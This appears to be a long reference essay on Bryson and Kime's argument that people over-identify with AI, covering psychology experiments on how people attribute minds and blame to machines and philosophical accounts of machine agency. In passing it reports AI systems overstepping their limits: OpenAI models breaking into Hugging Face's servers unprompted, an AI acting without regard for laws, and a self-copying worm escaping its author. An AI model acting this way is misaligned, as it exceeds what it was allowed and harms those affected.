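Bryson and Kime also use the worm's author to help explain the exaggerated hopes. They compare his wish to spread his program with parents' ambitions for their children. People would like to be more intelligent, stronger and longer-lived, and if they can't be, they would like their offspring to be. Bryson and Kime think this is why scientists and novelists have imagined self-replicating spaceships as the last home of Earth's intelligence, but they doubt that outlasting the solar system would be much better than ending with it.

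A more ordinary worry is that machines will do everything better than people. Bryson and Kime reply that people value doing things more than they value the results. Some people still write letters by hand because a letter loses something when it is too easy to write, and no machine can fall in love or enjoy gossip on someone else's behalf. This is a good answer to the fear that machines will make life pointless, but it doesn't help a translator who enjoys her work and is about to lose her income from it.

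Bryson and Kime leave room for obligations towards machines. Societies feel an obligation towards libraries, partly because libraries store knowledge for them. If it is wrong to burn books, it would also be wrong to destroy a machine that kept and communicated the same information. Some machine might therefore come to matter more than some person, but Bryson and Kime point out that people already put other things ahead of human lives. They fight wars to defend political systems and religions, and they accept road deaths for the convenience of cars.

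Computers make the choice easier because an owner can back up a program but not a person. Bryson and Kime think this allows people to be "unabashedly biased in favour of people". It also means a machine that produced science or art much faster than humans would not be entitled to all of society's resources, since ethics has always involved balancing obligations. They don't mention that copying makes a harmful program harder to get rid of, although the worm did its harm by copying itself.

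### The dangers of other artefacts

Bryson and Kime think AI carries the same danger of human misuse as factories, advertising, weapons and political systems, and that fear of ambitious machines distracts from this. Computers can magnify a mistake, as can levers and organised government. A program that runs a power supply needs the same care as the power supply itself.

Bryson and Kime illustrate responsible use with two systems of their time. Computer manufacturers used AI programs to check circuit designs, but still built and tested the circuits. Credit card companies used machine learning to spot unusual spending, and then had a person phone the customer. In the 2011 version, they add that the program may disable the card automatically before a person gets involved, in which case the customer can phone the company.

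Sotala and Yampolskiy use the same credit card example as a minor case of trouble caused by an autonomous system. They list it with automatic defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people, and with the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in the stock market. Human checks protect people only when there is time for them and somebody carries them out. Bryson (2026) was alarmed by how few people did so. The abstract of the keynote talk *The Limits of Artificial Agency* describes experienced researchers watching in horror as ordinary users hand control of their passwords and credit cards to systems that no one has validated.

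Political systems are a surprising item on the list of familiar artefacts, because nobody designed a modern state as a whole, it can harm everyone who lives in it, and no one can simply switch it off. If AI is dangerous in that way, the comparison isn't very comforting. Bryson makes a similar point on a larger scale in the slides for her 2026 talk. She counts writing and every machine as examples of AI, and argues that the intelligence explosion has already been going on for 12,000 years in the form of "AI-enhanced humans". These humans have converted fossil fuels and other living things into more biomass but fewer species. She writes "We're the Paperclips" in reply to believers in the runaway scenario, who often imagine a machine that turns the world into paperclips while pursuing a harmless goal.

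Nobody planned the loss of those species or controlled the process that caused it, so Bryson's example fits badly with the 2011 claim that the danger lies in misuse by the people in control. It is closer to what Sotala and Yampolskiy fear from indifferent machines, except that here the indifferent system is human society.

"There is no Singularity" belongs to the same line of thought. Bryson and Kime call the vision of a world at the mercy of machines a trick of perspective. People compare an imagined far future with the present and leave out the gradual change in between, which they are already living through. This is a fair criticism of how many people picture the future, and the mistake resembles the one Brooks named after Hollywood. But Bryson and Kime never argue that the intervening time will be long. In the growth models, a machine whose improvement accelerates also changes continuously,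 and for the first year it is hard to tell from one whose improvement slows down. In 2011 they add that if AI speeds up change, people must also use it to get better at tracking and governing change.

### What changed after 1998

The 2011 paper keeps the main argument of the 1998 version, and many of its sentences. The revisions mostly make it more cautious.

| Subject | 1998 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
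| People's relation to programs | Humans have "designed and controlled" them | Humans have "designed, commissioned and operated" them |
| Purpose of ethics | Most research finds that its primary or even sole purpose is social cohesion | Social cohesion is a significant part of it |
| Source of ethical reactions | Often primarily empathy | Empathy or identification is a significant source |
| Responsibility | A role that society assigns | No equivalent passage |
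| Precautions | Regular audits by people, possibly with monitoring by different kinds of program | The precautions people take against human error, such as auditing |
| Status of the argument | "Primarily speculative", with some testable hypotheses | No such statement |

The word "controlled" was hard to defend in a paper about a worm that had escaped its author's control. Bryson and Kime don't explain why they dropped the word, but the new wording is more accurate because a person can commission and operate a program without being able to control it.

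Bryson and Kime rightly called their argument speculative in 1998, and in 2011 they still had no experiment of their own to support it. They cite research on child development and the evolution of cooperation, but that research could be sound even if people identify with machines for some other reason, such as a face or a friendly voice.

They also replaced the opening story about Brooks at Tufts with two quotations. In one, Vinge claims that the human era will end shortly after the creation of superhuman intelligence. In the other, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz compares technologists' visions of the future to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful into heaven.

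### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if people do fear machines because they over-identify with them, the machines could still be dangerous. A woman who checks her stove five times every night because she is anxious may, one night, have left it on. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

Explaining why people hold a belief can still weaken the case for it. If 60 per cent of people would fear talking machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, then a survey in which 60 per cent say they are afraid is no evidence of danger. This weakens arguments that rely on how common the fear is, or on the feeling that a clever machine would obviously want to rule. Bostrom's argument is unaffected, because readers can assess its premises without relying on anyone's feelings.

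The other side can use the same kind of explanation. Bryson and Kime say that people want to separate themselves from anything similar enough to threaten their sense of uniqueness. If so, people should start looking for differences between themselves and machines as soon as machines can talk, and should tend to underestimate the machines. Bryson and Kime locate what matters about people in emotion and experience. A critic could attribute this view to the same desire for uniqueness, but that would not show whether the view is right.

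Bryson and Kime have a good reply, because they explain the fear and also give a reason to think it is mistaken. They argue that the desires for power, love and community came together in people through accidents of evolution, and that a machine made for a purpose has no such history. If that is correct, over-identification only has to explain why so many clever people have overlooked it.

So the case depends on the claim about motives, and Bryson and Kime concede a good deal here. They allow that people can build power-seeking systems, and they say only that AI systems "need not have" motives, which is compatible with many of them having some. They would answer that anyone who builds a power-seeking system has made a choice, like someone who builds a weapon, and that other people should watch those who make such choices. This is persuasive if machines seek power only when somebody has deliberately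 made them do so, but the claim of instrumental convergence is that they may seek it even when nobody has.

Someone can also worry about machines without mistaking them for people. In a September commentary, UnHerd (2026) describes AI as starting to show a capacity for agency but not for consciousness. Given a simple task, the AI appears to use its initiative, with no regard for human laws or morals. The commentary still places responsibility for future harms on the humans who set the AI in motion. Over-identification can't easily explain this fear, because the commentary explicitly denies that the machine is conscious or to blame.

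### Moral agents in the title

The paper's title suggests an explanation of why people perceive machines as moral agents, but the term "moral agent" never appears in the body. Bryson and Kime write about identification, motives, obligation and "ethical status", and they don't define moral agency. Much of their discussion is about moral patients. For example, they consider whether it would be wrong to unplug a conscious computer and what people owe to a machine that preserves their culture.

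Identification explains why people treat something as a moral patient much better than it explains why they hold it responsible. Parents identify with their newborn more than with almost anyone else, but they don't blame it for anything. A jury can find a man guilty of murder without feeling any kinship with him. Survey evidence also separates these two judgements, and *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) finds that the split between perceived agency and perceived experience holds for AI systems too.

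A passage in the 1998 version could fill the gap. In it, Bryson and Kime answer the fear that successful AI would prove human minds to be deterministic, so that nobody would be responsible for anything. They reply that people are responsible for what they do if society considers them to be. On this view, a machine would become a moral agent if society treated it as one. People who over-identified with a machine might accept it as a member of their society and then blame it for what it did. Bryson and Kime left this passage out of the version that has "Moral Agents" in its title.

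Bryson does define moral agents in her 2026 slides. They are those whom a society considers responsible for their actions, and responsibility is something that moral agents assign to each other as peers. But if being a moral agent just means being treated as one, a society that treats machines as moral agents can't be factually wrong about it. Bryson can still say that it would be a bad decision. She warns that people often use AI to blur accountability, and a company could do this effectively if its customers blamed the machine. That is an argument about what people should do, whereas the 2011 paper presents over-identification as a mistake about what machines are.

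### Programs that learn

Bryson and Kime could say what Deep Blue's program lacked because people had written it and could read it. Developers don't write a large language model's behaviour directly. They choose the network's structure, the text it learns from and the training method. Training then sets billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to check whether the model contains a representation of power. Bryson and Kime knew about machine learning, since the credit card programs used it, but those programs learned one narrow skill and passed difficult cases to a person.

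Learning also weakens the argument from evolution. A language model didn't evolve, but it learns from an enormous amount of writing by evolved creatures about ambition, revenge and the fear of death. It can discuss power at length, so it must in some sense represent power, though it need not want it, just as an actor who plays Macbeth need not want to be king. But a model could imitate ambitious behaviour without feeling ambitious, and the fact that it never evolved is no longer a good reason to rule this out.

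Bryson answers that learned systems are still engineered. In her 2026 slides, she attributes the success of deep learning to mathematics, systems engineering, chips first made for games and data from smartphones. She describes an AI "friend" as a foundation model derived from human culture, guardrails that people have designed and trained, and a memory for each user. The foundation model predicts the most likely output in a given context, and the guardrails are extra context that suppresses bad outputs. In her view, when such a system produces a falsehood, it is making an adequate prediction from a part of the data that contains too little information, rather than lying or hallucinating. She calls the whole system "by no means autonomous". *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* similarly argues that ethical failures in AI are failures of governance that stem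 from human design choices, even if opaque systems make it harder to say who is responsible.

This answer is convincing about responsibility. A company that trains and sells a model can't excuse itself by saying it didn't write each output. On this view, OpenAI was responsible when its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had told them to. The answer is less convincing about danger. An engineer who builds a bridge from a material she doesn't understand is responsible if it falls, but her responsibility doesn't make the bridge any safer. Bryson partly concedes this when she describes the AI friend. People design the guardrails, but they need them because a model that has learned from human culture produces things they didn't ask for.

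### Experience as a cure

Bryson and Kime think that experience with AI would make people less likely to over-identify with it. They suggest that students build AI "portraits" of themselves and each other to learn how the programs work and where they fail to resemble people. In future, they write, children should find it as easy to distinguish a friend from an artificial companion as from a painted portrait.

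Millions of people have since talked to language models, and in 2026 Bryson still complained that businesses were exploiting the tendency to see machines as human. This doesn't refute the proposal, because people learn much less about a chatbot by using it than they would by building one. In an interview recorded in 2023 for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson urged companies to show people how their "AI toys" are made. She didn't think this would spoil anyone's enjoyment, since people fall in love with characters in novels while knowing that they aren't real. By the same reasoning, though, understanding a machine may correct people's beliefs about it without changing how much they care about it.

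AI may also be getting harder to understand. Bryson and Kime wanted to make it "visible and understood where it already exists". But Pettersen (2026), in *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, reports that Robert West and Horvitz, whose remark about the Rapture opens the 2011 paper, argue in *Science* that AI may not remain intelligible to people for much longer. If Horvitz and West are right, a student who builds a simple portrait of herself will learn how that program works, but not much about the model on her phone.

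## Experiments on how people attribute minds and blame to machines

Psychologists can test the theory that people see machines as being like themselves because machines talk and reason. Researchers have asked thousands of people what they think machines know, feel and deserve, and the results support only part of the theory. People are more willing to blame a machine that can talk and reason, but they care more about one that shows emotion.

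### Agency and experience

Much of this research builds on a 2007 survey in which Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner asked 2,399 people about the minds of different beings, including a baby, a dog, a frog and a social robot. The answers varied along two dimensions, agency and experience. "Agency" here means the capacity to plan and act, including self-control, memory and thought. "Experience" means the capacity to feel, including pain, fear and joy. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reports that people credited the robot with more self-control, planning and thought than a chimpanzee, a dog or a baby. These ratings measure only perceived agency, so a high score doesn't show that a machine has functional or genuine agency.

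People mostly base responsibility on agency and moral concern on experience. Gray and Wegner later argued that people also tend to see a being as either an agent or a patient, so the more they blame it, the less they pity it. Bryson and Kime's theory instead suggests that people who identify with a machine become more willing both to hold it responsible and to protect it.

### Letting machines decide

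In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies. Each of the first four had about 240 participants from the United States and Canada. Participants read about a decision made by either a human or a computer, and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it.

| Decision | Human | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
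| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the surgery and drone studies, the human and the computer made the same choice with the same result, so participants weren't just assuming that the computer would choose badly. People still preferred the human in later studies where the decision turned out well.

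Participants also rated the decision-makers' minds. The parole computer scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, while the human committee scored 3.88 and 3.70. In the surgery and drone studies, these ratings statistically accounted for nearly all of the difference in acceptability. Participants in those studies had read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", so they had practically been told how to rate its experience. But Bigman and Gray repeated the drone study without that description and got much the same result.

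It is less clear that people objected because the computer lacked feeling. When Bigman and Gray made a machine seem more capable of feeling, people didn't find its decisions any more acceptable. Limiting the machine to giving advice did make it more acceptable, as did stressing its expertise very heavily.

Participants objected to the computers while seeing too little mind in them. These results count against the idea that people fear machines because they mistake them for people. Participants may even have underestimated how much mind the computers had. They rated the surgery computer 2.31 for communicating, thinking and planning, although in the story it had just decided whether to operate on a child.

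### Blame for the same wrong

Maninger and Shank (2022), in *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations*, compared people's reactions to almost identical wrongs by humans and machines. In one scene, a human or robot referee makes bad calls to help a favoured team. In another, someone turns up the television while their boss talks about his military service, or a smart home system does the same to its user. In the larger of two studies, 281 people each rated six scenes. The average wrongness rating was 3.56 out of 5 for humans and 3.41 for machines, a small difference, and participants also blamed the machines less.

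Participants' judgments differed more on what kind of wrong it was. They classed disrespect to someone in charge as a violation of authority in 56.4 per cent of answers when a person showed it, but in only 20.7 per cent when a machine did. If people saw machines as members of their society, they would presumably expect machines to respect its hierarchy.

In other experiments, people blamed machines more. Stuart and Kneer report that in work by Bertram Malle and colleagues, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In two studies of car accidents, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same harm. One proposed explanation is that people partly forgive human drivers because they identify with them, which they don't do with AI drivers.

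### Whether people mean it literally

People can say a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes without believing that it wants anything. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Stuart and Kneer tested whether people who say that a robot knows something are only taking this stance.

In one experiment, 513 Americans read a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a man, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. The story ended either with heavy rain diluting the fertiliser so that nobody suffered, or with a dry season that left many people seriously ill.

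Participants judged the action about equally wrong whoever Jarvis was, and far more wrong if Jarvis knew. They then rated four statements on one screen: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If they had been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for it. They showed no significant sign of this preference, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

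The experiment doesn't establish this, because participants had read in the story that "Jarvis knows this". A participant who agreed that the robot knew may have just been accepting the story, as a reader of Aesop agrees that the fox wanted the grapes. Participants could also agree with all four statements, since anyone who knows something has information about it. A better test would describe only what the robot detected and did, and ask people to choose one wording.

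On the other side, *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review that found users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically investigated which states of mind are expressed by statements attributing mental states to chatbots. People might sincerely believe these statements or only be willing to make them.

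Bryson and Kime are mainly concerned with attributions of desire, and the evidence on these is mixed. In a separate study, Kneer found people as willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot as to a human. But Stuart and Kneer also describe an experiment by Maartje de Graaf and Malle in which people explained both robot and human behaviour by beliefs and desires, but mentioned needs and wants less often for the robot. People may therefore attribute knowledge to a machine more readily than desires.

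In the Jarvis experiment, participants surprisingly blamed the robot less than the man or the company when people fell ill, and less than they blamed the same robot when nobody was harmed. The second difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the pollution, and not significant when it didn't, so the finding needs to be replicated. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm people look for a human to hold responsible. This tendency would partly protect against the blurring of accountability that Bryson warns about.

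### Language, reasoning and emotion

In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart (2021) gave 347 people a similar story with three versions of the robot. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had those concepts too, could hold a conversation, and could form and test hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third also had something like emotions, and had learned "distress" by association with a low battery or an overheating motor.

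Participants blamed the second robot much more than the first, but they blamed the third no more than the second. This is the best experimental support for Bryson and Kime, because language and reasoning increased blame and emotion did not. However, the second robot gained concepts, language and an understanding of minds at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The participants may also have been reasoning sensibly, since a robot with no concept of human health can hardly know that it is endangering someone's health.

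Kneer and Stuart also concluded that people blame a company less when it uses a more sophisticated robot. Participants did think it less wrong for the company to use the two more sophisticated robots, but the difference in blame narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The experiment therefore makes Bryson's worry plausible but doesn't confirm it.

In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm various imaginary artificial beings. They randomly varied 11 features across 30,238 profiles so that they could separate the effect of a humanlike body, for example, from the effect of the emotions people might expect to go with it. Expressing emotions and making moral judgements mattered most, followed by recognising emotions, cooperating with people and having a humanlike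 body. Moral judgement arguably counts as reasoning, but language was not among the top five features. The capacity to make moral judgements increased concern, which counts against the idea that people must see a being as either an agent or a patient.

*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which a chatbot's self-reflection and emotional expression influenced whether people judged it to be conscious more than its apparent knowledge did. The same cue made some people more likely to see consciousness and others less likely. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a phrase that makes a system seem more conscious. Language therefore matters here mainly as a way of expressing self-doubt and feeling.

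People can also attribute minds to machines that say little. The review *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to a robot vacuum cleaner. Appearance has an effect too. Stuart and Kneer mention a brain-scanning study in which 20 people interacted with a computer, two kinds of robot and a person. The brain regions that people normally use to think about other minds were more active when the partner was more humanlike.

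Bryson and Kime's theory explains blame towards machines better than it explains moral obligations to them, because when people decide which machines it would be wrong to harm, they first consider whether the machine seems to have emotions.

### Surveys of chatbot users

In the best-known survey of beliefs about chatbots, published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked a stratified sample of 300 people in the United States whether ChatGPT could be conscious, reason, make plans or feel emotions (University of Waterloo, *Is AI conscious?*). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67 per cent allowed some possibility that it was conscious.

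The article's headline exaggerates this result, because the 67 per cent includes people who thought consciousness unlikely but possible, a view some experts share. Most experts think current chatbots aren't conscious, and others consider the evidence inconclusive. The public therefore seems to go further than the experts, but not as far as "most people say yes" suggests. *AI and Consciousness* also cites a 2025 study by Ladak and Lucius Caviola as evidence that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

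How intelligent people think a chatbot is may matter more in practice than how conscious they think it is. In an experiment on advice, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* found that people attributed memory and similar abilities to a model more often than happiness and similar feelings. Those who thought the model more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice, but those who thought it more conscious were not. *The Embodied Hijack* reports that users also treat fluent answers as evidence of understanding, even when the system's failures at unfamiliar tasks suggest otherwise. This is the mistake Brooks describes, confusing performance with competence, and people can make it without thinking that the machine feels anything.

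### Whether experience corrects the error

Bryson and Kime hoped that experience with AI would teach people that "AI is not us". Colombatto and Fleming found instead that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. This is only a correlation, and people who find a chatbot humanlike may enjoy using it more. But if ordinary use strongly discouraged people from attributing consciousness to AI, heavy users should be the most sceptical.

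Chatbot use has since spread. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of American adults said in February that they used chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, when Pew asked a slightly different question. If using chatbots leads people to attribute consciousness to them, a repeat of Colombatto and Fleming's survey should now find more such attributions.

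Knowing how a system works doesn't reliably stop people from attributing a mind to it. Stuart and Kneer describe a study by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti in which people read about AI systems that had caused harm. When the description included information about the system's algorithm, people attributed more of a mind to the system and blamed it more. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's conversational systems, was sentient, partly because it could discuss emotions and morality. Google and other scientists rejected the claim.

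Reading about an algorithm is very different from writing one, though, and we can't generalize from one engineer. A school could test Bryson and Kime's proposal about AI portraits by randomly assigning some students to build a simple chatbot and others only to use one, and asking both groups before and after what they think such systems know, want and feel.

Even that experiment would show only whether the students had changed their minds, not whether they had been wrong before. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes whether a system is conscious from whether, and why, people think it is. Colombatto and Fleming would have obtained the same figures whether heavy users had been fooled by fluent conversation or had noticed something real.

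## What a machine would need to be a genuine agent

Whether a chatbot has any real agency for its users to notice depends on what genuine agency requires, which has long been disputed. Five cases show how the views differ: a thermostat, Brooks's Roomba, a chess program, a company, and an AI agent of the kind people use in 2026. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks the agent one evening to find out why her website has become slow. Working through the night without help, it reads the server's logs, tests whether the database is the cause, rules that out, finds an enormous photograph on the front page, shrinks it, and leaves her a report.

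### Consciousness and real intentionality

The philosopher John Searle thought that no program could make a machine a genuine agent. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out what the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that convince the people outside that he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

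The symbols that the man handles in Searle's Chinese room have no intentionality of their own. They are about restaurants or the weather only for the people who read them, as a shopping list is about eggs only because someone uses it that way. Searle called this derived intentionality. A thirsty woman's desire for water is about water regardless of how anyone else interprets it. Searle held that a state can have this intrinsic kind of intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so, and that brains produce consciousness through their biology. He thought a simulated brain would understand nothing, just as a simulated stomach digests nothing. He accepted that machines could be conscious, since he regarded the brain as one, but he thought they would need the brain's causal powers as well as a program. He also drew the separate inference that computers pose no threat of their own.

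A common reply is that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. This answer relies on an intuition about a feat no person could perform. No single nerve cell understands Chinese either, so one part's failure to understand proves little about the whole. But the reply doesn't show that the room understands, and neither side has persuaded the other.

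*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) takes a similar view of language models. A model estimates the probability of each possible next word, then usually picks one partly at random, a step called sampling. Keshet argues that sampling is not a choice, and that moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it says and acts for reasons. He is right about sampling, since a roulette ball doesn't choose a number. His further point, that learned probabilities fully describe how a model works, is less decisive, because physics may fully describe how a brain works and people still act for reasons. To separate the two cases, Keshet needs the claim that only people have intrinsic intentionality, which Searle's critics dispute.

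Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. But the shop owner learns from the agent's report which photograph caused the trouble. She may be surer that the report means something than that meaning requires intentions, so she could reject that premise instead. Even if the report is meaningless, the agent has still changed her website.

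### A body and a grasp of the world

Brooks agreed with Searle that existing machines had very little intentionality, but he meant intentions and wants, which he thought machines could acquire. In his 2014 essay for Robohub, he wrote that deep learning gave a machine no intent or overarching goals. He thought a machine also needed to connect what it sensed with the rest of the world.

Brooks's main example of a machine that had made a start towards agency was the Roomba. He rated its intentions highly because it has three separate ways of detecting a stair and decides from moment to moment where to go, whereas most robots in 2014 repeated fixed movements or had a human operator. But the Roomba doesn't know that people have anything to do with the dirt it collects, or that its job is to clean their houses. Brooks pointed out that even a sheep treats humans as a special kind of thing and has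 expectations about them.

Brooks compared the Roomba with Baxter, a factory robot from his next company, Rethink Robotics. If Baxter dropped a part on the way to a box, it knew there was no point in moving its arm any further, and if it bumped into a person, it stopped and backed off. A person also trained it for each new task. But Baxter could not connect the person who trained it with the person who got in its way, because it did not put them in the same category.

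The symbol grounding problem is how to connect a machine's symbols with the things they stand for. Brooks wrote in 2014 that nobody was really trying to connect the knowledge of a program such as Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to a robot such as the Roomba. Companies are now trying to do this, for example with the DeepMind robots in the Mercedes-Benz factories.

Some of Searle's critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, but he answered that the cameras would only send more symbols into the Chinese room. Brooks's requirement is easier to test than Searle's. If a Roomba came to expect crumbs after a dinner party and waited for the guests to leave before it started cleaning, it would have some of the understanding that Brooks found missing, and an engineer could establish this without knowing whether the machine was conscious.

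The shop owner's agent is an awkward case for Brooks because, although it has no body, it reads the state of the server directly, and each change it makes affects what it reads next. Within the server, it arguably meets both conditions he set for robots in 1991, being situated and embodied. He could reply that it doesn't know what it is like for a customer to wait at a bus stop for a page to load. That is true, but human technicians also fix many things without knowing what it is like to depend on them.

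Others have asked for much more than Brooks. According to *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (Parthemore and Whitby, 2012), a moral agent must live within a moral culture, have a suitable body, be conscious of itself, possess a concept of morality and be able to communicate its moral agency to others. It must also be alive, though it need not consist of cells. The paper uses a borrowed definition of a living system as one that continually produces its own parts and maintains its own boundary. No AI system makes its own chips, so this requirement excludes all of them. But it is hard to see why producing its own parts should matter so much. If a machine could explain and defend its decisions as well as a judge can, people would hardly refuse to hold it responsible because someone else had supplied its parts.

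### Predicting a system by its beliefs and desires

Dennett thought that a machine has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it does, and that looking for something extra inside it was a mistake. Someone could in principle predict a chess program's next move by tracing the current through every transistor or working through the program line by line. It is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and can see that its queen is in danger. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes his claim that a system predictable in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

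John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1979 that even thermostats have beliefs, and Searle thought the remark discredited the whole approach. On Dennett's account, however, attributing beliefs to a system has to yield predictions worth making. "It believes the room is cold and wants it warmer" correctly predicts what a thermostat will do, but one can predict the same thing by looking at the wiring. As a system gains more ways to sense and act on the world, descriptions of its wiring become less useful and talk of beliefs becomes more useful. Dennett saw no sharp line between the thermostat and a person.

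*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that the intentional stance is a serious danger. People instinctively assume that anything they can converse with has a mind, and language models trigger this instinct although, according to the paper, they contain no beliefs or feelings. The warning about instinct is a good one, but Dennett's test is whether predictions made from the intentional stance come true. Anyone who had treated ChatGPT as an honest expert would have expected the functions it invented for Brooks's compiler to exist. That prediction would have failed, so Dennett's test counts against crediting ChatGPT with knowledge of the compiler's functions.

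A deeper worry is that Dennett makes agency depend on the observer. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the test but changes what it establishes. If the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, he argues, that is evidence that it really is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. He then sets three conditions for free will:

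- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals on the basis of states that function as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** those beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

The first condition is close to what most writers mean by genuine agency, and the other two add what a court looks for before it blames someone. List defines causal control precisely. In his example, his intention to vote "yes" causes him to raise his arm if he would not have raised it without that intention, and would still have raised it with that intention in slightly different circumstances. An engineer could test the shop owner's agent in the same way by telling it to cut costs instead of making the site faster, and seeing whether it now leaves the photograph alone and cancels an unused server. She could also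 reword the original request and see whether the agent still finds the photograph. If a slight change of wording makes it do something quite different, its goal does not control its behaviour.

List argues that a program can have alternatives even if its present state fixes its next step, because alternatives belong to the level at which people describe agents, rather than to the level of circuits or nerve cells. To explain why a shopper bought tea, an economist has to assume that the shopper could have bought coffee, whatever was going on in her brain. List cites a recent survey in which nearly 60 per cent of professional philosophers thought free will compatible with determinism. But the survey doesn't fully support his position, because some philosophers reach that view by dropping the requirement for alternatives, which he keeps. Dennett sometimes dropped it too. His example was Martin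 Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church, and whom we regard as having acted freely. List thinks that Luther could have given in, though he would have had to go against his values.

### Beliefs and desires in language models

Whether language models meet List's first condition is partly a factual question. Sceptics call them "stochastic parrots" that produce likely text without believing any of it, and point out that a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that training a model to predict text could still give it something like beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He also cites experiments by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates, however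 the prompt was phrased.

This is better evidence of belief than of desire, since a system can represent where Paris is without wanting to go there. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation, and they examine separately whether the models are disposed to act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the philosopher Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world, because the model produces them by exploiting a match between its internal states and those things. The paper objects that even if he is right, this doesn't show that the model does so intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that language models have the forms of agency people attribute to them.

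Desires are easier to attribute to language agents, which combine a model with a memory and the ability to act. *AI Wellbeing* describes such agents in a simulated world. Given what they had observed, they tended to act in ways that brought about a successful Valentine's Day party. If wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, these agents wanted the party to succeed.

A genuine agent also needs purposes of its own, and the shop owner gave her agent its purpose. Being given a purpose doesn't by itself rule out agency, since a human technician who does the same job at her request is certainly an agent. But the technician also has purposes that nobody assigned to him. He wants to get home, he may be proud of his work, and he could refuse. Without the shop owner's request, it isn't clear that her agent would want anything. It formed smaller goals during the night, such as finding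 out whether the database was to blame, but they all served hers. Its agency therefore seems real but derived from hers, and it looks more like the technician's the longer it pursues goals that nobody has given it.

### Moral agency without a mind

In a 2004 paper, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defined agency without requiring a mind. They counted a system as an agent if it and its surroundings act on each other (interactivity), it can change its own state without an outside prompt (autonomy), and it can change its own rules of behaviour as a result of what happens to it (adaptability). They considered such an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. List reports that they saw "substantial and important scope" for moral agents without free will or mental states.

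Whether a system qualifies as an agent also depends on the level at which someone describes it. The shop owner sees an agent that learns from a failed test and changes its approach. An engineer who examines only the model's billions of numbers sees that they stayed the same all night. Floridi and Sanders would say that both are right, because the system is adaptable at the owner's level of description but not at the engineer's.

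Floridi and Sanders separated accountability from responsibility. People can hold a harmful program to account by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, without supposing that it deserves blame. This makes "moral agent" a much broader term than it is for Bryson and Kime, who are concerned with responsibility. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of the term, but it also has practical consequences. Deleting a faulty program does not compensate a patient it has injured. She needs someone who can pay her, and calling the program a moral agent may distract her from looking for that person.

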